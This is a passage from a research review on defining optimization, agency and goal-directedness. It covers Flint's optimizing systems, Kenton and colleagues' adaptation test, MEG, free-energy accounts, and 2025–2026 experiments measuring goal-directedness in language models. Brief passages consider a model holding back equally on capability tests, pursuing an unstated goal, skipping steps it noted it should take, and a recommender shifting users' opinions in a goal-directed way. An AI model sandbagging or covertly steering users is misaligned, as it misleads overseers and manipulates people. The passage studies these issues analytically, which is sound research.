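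### The bottle cap

Definitions based only on how narrow an outcome is would count the bottle cap in Daniel Filan's example as an optimizer, which seems absurd. With the cap on, all the water molecules stay in the bottle. If each molecule were otherwise equally likely to be inside or outside, this would amount to one bit of optimization per molecule, or more than 10²⁵ bits for a half-liter bottle.

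Flint answers that the water merely stays where it is. The target set, in which all the water is inside, is no smaller than the basin of attraction, and a molecule moved outside has no tendency to go back in. He compares this to a rock on a beach, which holds together but doesn't move towards any smaller set of states.

This answer works for the cap, but it also seems to exclude some good regulators. Suppose Conant and Ashby's cow could still respond to icy air on its skin but lost its reserve mechanism for warming blood that had already cooled. Its blood would stay at the right temperature in an icy wind, but if someone cooled the blood directly, nothing would warm it. Like the water in the bottle, the cow's temperature would stay in its target set but couldn't return if something pushed it out.

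We could try to include this cow by making the target "warm blood and no wind" and letting the basin include windy states. But then we could make the bottle's target "water inside and nobody shaking it," and the cap would count again.

| System | Optimizing system? | Matched response with independent variables? |
|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | Yes, weakly | No |
| Ball in a valley with a robot | Yes | Yes |
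| Bottle cap | No | No |
| Cow without its reserve mechanism | No | Yes |

The verdicts on the ball and the cow differ because Flint looks at where a system goes, while Sommerhoff looks at whether its responses fit its circumstances.

### Which part has the purpose?

Rosenblueth and colleagues separate a "behaving object" from its surroundings and define both the goal and the error in terms of the object's state. They can therefore say that the torpedo seeks the ship and not the other way round. Flint puts the torpedo, the ship and the sea into one closed system, whose target is contact between torpedo and ship. That target would be the same if the ship were chasing the torpedo.

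Filan's other example is the human liver. A woman working to make money would soon stop making any if her liver failed, so Flint says Yudkowsky's definition might count the liver as an optimizer of her bank balance. In Flint's account, the woman and the economy together are an optimizing system, because she can overcome various obstacles to making money. But he thinks there is generally no answer to whether a particular part is doing the optimizing, and compares the question to asking whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting.

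Sommerhoff's account gives a better answer in this case. If the woman's employer closes, she looks for another job, while her liver carries on much as before. If her blood sugar falls, her liver releases glucose. Her behavior is matched to the job market with respect to her income, and her liver's activity to her blood with respect to its sugar level. This test can therefore distinguish a worker from her liver, though it might not pick out one part of a tree, since cells throughout the tree respond to their surroundings.

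Okasha makes a related distinction between goals and functions. We can call reaching a warmer place the goal of a swallow's migration or the goal of the swallow itself. A stag's antlers have a function, but it makes no sense to ask what their goal is. Similarly, the woman has the goal of making money, and her liver has functions that keep her alive to pursue it.

Treating the whole closed system as the unit also causes a problem in physics. If a ball could start from any of eight places in a valley and always ends at the bottom, its final position carries none of the 3 bits of information about where it started. Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, argues that such information must pass to something outside the agent. On this view, goal-directed behavior belongs to an open part of the world whose entropy is decreasing. In the ball's case, friction warms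 the valley slightly differently depending on where the ball started. If we described the ball, valley and air completely, the eight starting states would lead to eight different final states, so the system as a whole would not have converged.

To say that the ball reaches the bottom, Flint has to track its position and ignore the heat. He mentions that some systems converge along only some of their dimensions, but somebody has to choose those dimensions. Samengo concludes that whether a physical system shows goal-directed behavior depends on what we define as the agent. So the question of which part has the purpose arises again, though Flint hoped to avoid it by studying whole systems.

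Another option is to look for the source of direction outside the object. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) describes field theory, in which polarized light from the sky directs a dung beetle without having any intentions. The forum post *ball gravity has a downhill preference* treats a ball, the hill it is on and gravity as three separate contributors to the ball's rolling. The 1943 classification gives a reason to choose the beetle over the light, because the beetle supplies the energy for its own movement, but it gives no similar reason to choose the ball.

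### Can an outcome measure register a hopeless search?

A knight who searches for a nonexistent Holy Grail never reaches a state in which he has it. His optimization power is 0 bits if only finding the Grail matters, because every possible outcome is equally bad. Lee and McShea can't calculate his persistence, because the Grail has no location for him to move towards. Flint's definition doesn't apply either, because the knight and his surroundings have no tendency to reach the target.

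We could look for an outcome that the search does reach. A mouse that searches an empty grid for cheese eventually visits every square, and if we move it halfway through, it may still visit the squares it missed. An outcome measure can detect this, but a mouse that was only patrolling the grid would get the same score.

Putting some cheese in the grid would distinguish them, because the searching mouse would stop to eat it. In Flint's terms, the searching mouse and the grid would then form an optimizing system whose basin of attraction contains only states with cheese, so the empty grid lies outside it. An outcome measure can therefore detect a search for something absent if we also score what happens when the thing is present. This doesn't help with Hobbes's attempts to square the circle, because he could not succeed in any possible situation.

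Systems that fail by overcorrecting are a little easier to account for. Bedau explains that the traditional systems approach allowed for imperfect success by accepting systems that oscillate around their goals or approach them without reaching them. This would cover a machine whose errors are 8, −8, 8 and −8, but not one whose errors keep growing, even though Rosenblueth and colleagues thought the second machine had a goal too.

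A formal theory can allow for failure by specifying the goal separately from the outcome. *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels* (2014) uses a function that assigns an individual a goal based on its joint history with its environment. An individual that enters its goal state must stay there, and the function must keep assigning it the same goal. A knight who never finds the Grail doesn't violate either requirement. But we couldn't infer his goal from where he ends up, so we would need another way to identify it.

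### Is an optimizing system just an attractor?

In a review, Kosoy objects that Flint's definition restates the idea of an attractor and omits learning. Besides pandemics, Kosoy gives the example of global warming that feeds on itself, which Flint's definition counts as an optimizing system for higher temperatures. Another example is an expanding bubble of a different kind of vacuum, which some people fear a particle accelerator could create. These dangers have little in common with dangerous AI and need very different solutions. Kosoy also asks for an example of an AI system that optimizes without being an agent, since Flint's example of a non-agent optimizer is a tree.

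One reply is to accept the conclusion. *Defining optimization* counts attractors as optimizers and treats agents as the more interesting class. This is consistent, and it is adequate if we only want to describe how systems converge. But "optimizing system" then doesn't separate woodpeckers and torpedoes from balls in bowls, which is what Sommerhoff and Nagel wanted "goal-directed" to do.

The outcome-robustness measures also lost the cybernetic interest in learning. Ashby wanted to explain how a kitten learns to keep its distance from a fire, and Sommerhoff's account covered learned adaptation as well as reflexes. Flint's definition treats a mouse born knowing a hundred mazes the same as one that learned them, provided both reach the cheese from the same starting states. If we enlarged the system to include mazes that neither mouse has seen, the learner would probably have a wider basin.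 But the definition would still measure only how many mazes each mouse could solve, not how it came to solve them.

Flint's partial answer is retargetability. A small change to the robot's memory could make it take the ball somewhere else, but no tiny change would make a ball roll reliably to a different part of the valley, or turn a pandemic into a process that cures people. Flint suggests that changes like the one to the robot may point towards something like the concept of an agent, especially if we can use them to make a system's target match our own goals.

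Retargetability excludes Kosoy's natural disasters, but it doesn't require learning. Turning a thermostat's dial gives it a new target, which it reaches as reliably as the old one. A railway yard where wagons roll downhill to a siding set by a switch is also retargetable. Moving the switch redirects every wagon, although gravity moves the wagons and nothing in the yard measures an error. In the thermostat, the yard and the robot, a small part determines the target. This is a little like the inner representation that philosophers looked for after Nagel, but it is a much weaker requirement.

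A system that seems especially purposeful could also score low on retargetability. Suppose an engineer gave the robot several copies of its goal and a program that restored any copy that changed. A small change to its memory would no longer redirect it, so it would be less retargetable, even though it would pursue the same goal more persistently.

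## Can one definition keep both sets of intuitions?

Dennett held that reasons move agents to act. Kenton and colleagues turn this idea into a test. They define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. For example, a firm chooses its price because it expects that price to bring the most profit, so it would choose a different one if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

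The definition borrows from both traditions. It connects what a system does with what it expects and prefers, as the intentional stance does, and it tests the system by changing its circumstances, as Sommerhoff and Ashby did. But Flint would move the mouse and see whether it still gets to the cheese, while Kenton and colleagues would change what the mouse's moves accomplish and see whether the mouse moves differently.

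### The mouse on the ice

Their mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. Because of the ice, it goes the way it chose 75% of the time and slides the other way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. This mouse can't smell the cheese, but it can learn the odds from earlier days. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7.

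The causal model has three ordinary variables: the mouse's choice, the square it ends up in, and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a *mechanism variable*, which sets how the ordinary variable depends on the ones before it. The mechanism for the choice is the mouse's policy, the mechanism for the square is the chance of slipping, and the mechanism for getting the cheese is the probability that the cheese is on each side. We could change an ordinary variable by carrying the mouse to the left square one day without warning. Changing a mechanism could mean putting the cheese on the left nine days in ten from now on and giving the mouse time to find out.

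| Chance of going the chosen way | Chance the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance of cheese if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 70% | 30% |
| 75% | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 90% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 10% | 70% | 30% |

A mouse that wants cheese and knows the odds should choose right in the first and last rows and left in the other two. The algorithm looks for such changes by varying one variable at a time, with the others held fixed, and checking whether the policy changes.

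The algorithm then has to work out why the policy responds. Suppose we carry the mouse to a random square whatever it chooses. If the mouse then ignores the odds, it had been responding to them because of what its choice could achieve, so the algorithm marks the choice as a decision. Now suppose we let the mouse move freely but hand out cheese at random, wherever it ends up. If the mouse stops responding to how slippery the ice is, its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. Nothing in the model comes after getting the cheese, so the algorithm marks getting the cheese as a utility, something the mouse cares about for its own sake.

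Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithm correctly identifies decisions and utilities if agents always choose optimally and know about every change. It can recognize a decision under weaker conditions, because the policy only has to change. A mouse that picks the better side 80% of the time would therefore count as an agent. So would a mouse that reliably picks the worse side, because the algorithm identifies which outcome matters to the mouse but not whether the mouse likes it.

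Kenton and colleagues' definition is stricter than Sommerhoff's in one respect. A mouse with a fixed rule of going towards the smell of cheese meets Sommerhoff's condition, because its moves match the cheese's position. It doesn't meet theirs, because if the ice became so slippery that the mouse usually slid the wrong way, it would keep following the same rule and usually miss the cheese. Ashby distinguished the development of a mechanism from its operation, and Kenton and colleagues require something like development.

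Whether a system counts as an agent therefore depends on how long we wait before measuring it. Kenton and colleagues measure a policy after learning has settled, which strictly takes infinitely many trials. A mouse with a habit of going left might look like a simple device for a week and like an agent after a month of finding the cheese on the right.

### Rocks, thermostats and their makers

A rock that happens to block a pipe fails the adaptation test because it doesn't adapt to anything. Kenton and colleagues use this case against Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices, which considers only a system's actual behavior and so might classify it as an agent when that behavior fits a goal by luck. They add that a system with one binary choice has a policy too short to compress further, although it may still adapt. They also object that Flint doesn't specify which part of an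 optimizing system is the agent. Retargetability doesn't identify that part, because changing almost any variable would change the outcome.

A thermostat is harder to classify. If someone changes the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still turn it on whenever the room is cold, so the thermostat by itself isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning the same way, because the training process would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy no longer changes.

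Wiener would probably have disagreed about the thermostat. Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, recall that he explained thermostats and body temperature control by the same negative feedback. He and Rosenblueth also thought that a designer's purposes were irrelevant to whether a machine had a purpose of its own. He could have replied that swapping the heater for a cooler turns negative feedback into positive feedback. The thermostat then stops correcting errors, but this doesn't show that it had no purpose before. The reply works if purpose just means correcting errors, but it doesn't explain why someone connected the thermostat the right way round, which we can explain only by referring to its makers.

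Dennett also considered whether a thermostat would notice if someone connected it to something else, but he thought its failure to notice only put it near the bottom of a scale. He would have disagreed with the verdict on finished policies, too. We predict a Go program better by assuming it wants to win, even if nobody will ever train it again. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that, if we accept Dennett's criterion, the usefulness of ascribing agency to AI systems is at least good evidence that they really are agents.

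Including a system's creators also makes a great many things count as agents. If bottles had wider necks, manufacturers would make wider caps, so a bottle cap together with its manufacturer is an agent. This is true, but we learn almost nothing about the cap from it.

The choice of variables also affects what counts as a decision or a utility. In another of Kenton and colleagues' examples, someone draws a blueprint for a thermometer, and the finished thermometer gives correct or incorrect readings. With all three variables in the model, the blueprint is the decision and a correct reading is the utility. The thermometer becomes the decision if we leave out the blueprint, or the utility if we leave out the readings instead. Kenton and colleagues accept that these labels depend on the modeler's frame, so Rajcic and Søgaard's objection that goal-directedness is relative to a model still applies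 to their definition.

Even so, Kenton and colleagues' test can reveal goals that are easy to miss. For example, a recommendation system might try to maximize *predicted* clicks using a model of each user's original opinions, which gives it no obvious reason to change anyone's mind. But its designers may have built the click predictor from data on how past users behaved after seeing recommendations. If people's opinions had shifted differently in response, the data would have been different, and so would the system's policy. Under the test, the system may therefore be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way.

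### Does adapting require beliefs?

If a mouse adapts well enough, we can infer from its choices what it would have to know. Suppose we put the cheese on the left on a randomly chosen share *m* of days and leave it to the usual odds on the rest. The cheese is then on the right with probability (1 − *m*) × 0.9. With the original ice, the mouse should choose right until this probability falls below one half, when *m* is about 0.444. If we didn't know the usual odds, we could calculate them from the value of *m* at which the mouse switched: 0.5/(1 − 0.444) ≈ 0.9.

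Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt use switching points like this one in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024). They prove that, in almost all environments that meet their assumptions, the best policies under every mixture of local changes contain enough information to reconstruct the causes of the agent's utility and their probabilities. Adapting perfectly to enough changes therefore requires something like accurate beliefs. This links the two traditions unusually closely, since robustness comes from cybernetics and belief from Dennett. But Kenton and colleagues require only some adaptation, and the theorem doesn't cover agents that act on false beliefs.

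*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) builds on Kenton and colleagues' definition and explicitly requires an agent to represent how its actions relate to outcomes. It also cites the 1943 essay by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow when comparing this kind of agency with human agency.

Like other tests of what a system would do, this one works for a goal whose object may not exist, such as the knight's goal of finding the Holy Grail, but not for a mathematically impossible goal, such as Hobbes's goal of squaring the circle.

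### Objections from the designers of MEG

In an appendix comparing this definition with their own measure, MEG, MacDermott and colleagues object that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism. We can draw essentially the same causal model of a mouse with or without mechanism variables. The algorithm finds an agent only when we include them, while MEG gives the same score either way.

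Kenton and colleagues partly answer this. In repeated trials, a change to a mechanism lasts long enough for the mouse to learn about it, while a change to an ordinary variable doesn't. It is less clear how to apply this distinction to a language model. Suppose we tell the model in its prompt that "left" now moves it right, and it switches its moves accordingly. We could say that it has adapted its policy to a new mechanism, which would make it an agent. We could equally say that it has a single fixed policy and that the prompt is just another observation, in which case it may not be an agent.

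MacDermott and colleagues prefer a score to a yes-or-no answer. They also regard the algorithm as theoretical, whereas they have computed MEG for small grids.

"Measuring Goal-Directedness" acknowledges, however, that MEG may fail in new situations, and the mouse on the ice shows how applying it to deliberately changed environments could help. In the first row of the table, a mouse that always goes right gets the same MEG as one that adapts, 0.69 nats. If we use all four rows equally often and require one goal and one level of competence to predict every choice, the adapting mouse still scores 0.69 nats per choice, but the mouse that always goes right scores 0 because it picks the better side only half the time.

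Combining the two methods this way measures goal-directedness by degree and detects lucky fits. But, as with the mice in two rooms, the score depends on how often we use each environment. If nine trials in ten come from the first row and the rest from the second, the mouse that always goes right scores 0.37.

### Grading purpose by foresight

Beni and Friston propose a different way to separate simple from sophisticated purposes. They use Friston's free energy principle, which describes self-organizing systems as keeping their observations unsurprising according to a predictive model. The quantity that such a system reduces is

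F = −ln P(o | m) + KL[Q(s) ‖ P(s | o, m)].

The first term measures how surprising the observation *o* is under the model *m*. The second measures how far the system's beliefs Q about the world's hidden state *s* are from those Bayes' rule would give. A person who feels too warm can reduce the first term by moving into the shade, or the second by concluding that the day is hot.

But a cooling cup of tea also fits this kind of description. Tea that starts 8 degrees warmer than the room might be 4, then 2, then 1 degree warmer, like a feedback device that halves its error at each step. Beni and Friston accept that the tea is goal-directed in a basic sense. But they say it lacks *temporal depth*, because its current temperature and surroundings determine what happens next, and we don't need to suppose that it expects anything.

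A person who adds cold milk to the tea has a model with temporal depth, so she can compare what would happen if she drank it now, added milk or took a small sip. In Beni and Friston's terms, she reduces *expected* free energy, which is how bad she expects an action's outcome to be minus the information she expects to gain from it. A sip is worthwhile if she risks only a slightly burned tongue and learns how hot the tea is.

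The 1943 essay also ranked purposeful behavior by prediction, but in its example a cat chasing a mouse only had to predict where the mouse would run. Beni and Friston require a system to predict the consequences of its own possible actions. This conflicts with Kenton and colleagues' definition in some cases.

| System | Would it adapt its policy if its actions had different effects? | Does it predict the effects of its own possible actions? |
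|---|---|---|
| Rock in a pipe | No | No |
| Thermostat by itself | No | No |
| Chess program with fixed rules | No | Yes |
| Natural selection | Yes, over generations | No |
| Person adding milk to tea | Yes | Yes |

If we changed how knights move, the chess program would keep planning many moves ahead by the old rules. Natural selection would favor different traits if the environment changed, but it doesn't foresee anything. A definition could require both adaptation and foresight, but it would exclude most of the machines Wiener wanted to include.

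Temporal depth keeps more of the intentional stance than feedback does, since the predicted outcome need not happen or even be possible. But temporal depth is hard to measure. Beni and Friston call it a measure and describe clear cases at each end, without calculating it for any system. They also write that sophisticated systems "look as if they" evaluate consequences, which leaves open whether the predictive model is in the system or only in our description of it.

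### Trying and being able

Everitt and colleagues separate trying from being able by measuring what share of its ability a system uses. In March and April 2025, they tested eight language models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on tasks with simulated blocks.

| Task | What the model had to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest possible tower from two of them | Estimating heights |
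| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Thinking of arrangements, evaluating them and choosing the best |
| Plan and execute | Do the same, then build the towers | The same abilities, plus building a given arrangement |
| Combined | Do all of this without knowing the heights in advance | All of the above |

They ran each task and each ability test 30 times per model with three, four and five blocks. For the first task, they ran 10,000 simulations in which they added the model's usual errors to the true heights and picked the two blocks that then seemed tallest. Two randomly chosen blocks have a combined height of 15 centimeters on average. If the simulated towers averaged 17 centimeters and the model's own towers averaged 16, the model would score (16 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.5.

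Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities on every task, and their remaining shortfall may have been due to chance. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, noted that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. Three of its readings were above 10 centimeters, so they must have been wrong.

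Goal-directedness also differed from performance. None of the models did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came close to doing as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building towers when that was its only job, but did no better than the others on the full task, so it got a lower goal-directedness score. The models' ranking was roughly the same across tasks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results on the first task, though not to the level its abilities allowed.

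The experiment also tested persistence. During the plan-and-execute task, each action had a 20% chance of turning into a random one, and each update had a 20% chance of including a distracting passage from Wikipedia. In a separate test, a tower of blocks fell and the model could rebuild it or give up. Apart from the Gemini models, models with higher goal-directedness scores tended to rebuild more.

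This design captures the idea that a purpose can fail, and it includes disturbances of the kind that interested cyberneticians. But it assumes that models try harder on the small tests than on the larger tasks. A model that held back equally on both would seem to be doing its best. The scores also apply only to the goal in the prompt. A model trained to keep its answers short might stop measuring because it was pursuing that goal instead. Much more capable models have since replaced all eight, so the method is now more interesting than the scores.

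#### Work from 2026

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* accounts for the agent's beliefs, which MEG leaves out. The researchers trained a small neural network to reconstruct GPT-OSS-20B's map of a maze from its activations. The network identified about 70% of the squares correctly and usually placed the goal within two squares of its true position. The researchers then compared the model's moves with the best moves on the reconstructed map.

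On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze were optimal on the map. This suggests that many of them came from false beliefs, but some would match the map by chance. In an open maze with the goal up and to the right, for example, two of the four possible moves are optimal, so some mistakes would be optimal even on a map with the goal in a random place. The real maze predicted the model's behavior slightly better than the map did. About 87% of all moves were optimal in the real maze, and 82.5% were optimal on the map. Changing the activations affected the model's choices only when the researchers changed every layer at once, so it isn't certain that the model uses the map they found.

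The test in *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) uses five dimensions, rather than a single essential feature, to rate how far an AI system functions like an intentional actor. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists them as purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment and coherence. Chiappetta and Mahari derived the dimensions from American case law and philosophical writing about intent, and they want regulators and companies to use the ratings to decide how much oversight a system needs.

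Separate ratings can preserve intuitions that a single score would hide, but someone still has to decide what should raise or lower each rating. Chiappetta and Mahari's purpose rating is higher for a system that keeps its goal when someone tries to redirect it, whereas Flint thought that being easy to redirect might be part of what makes something an agent.
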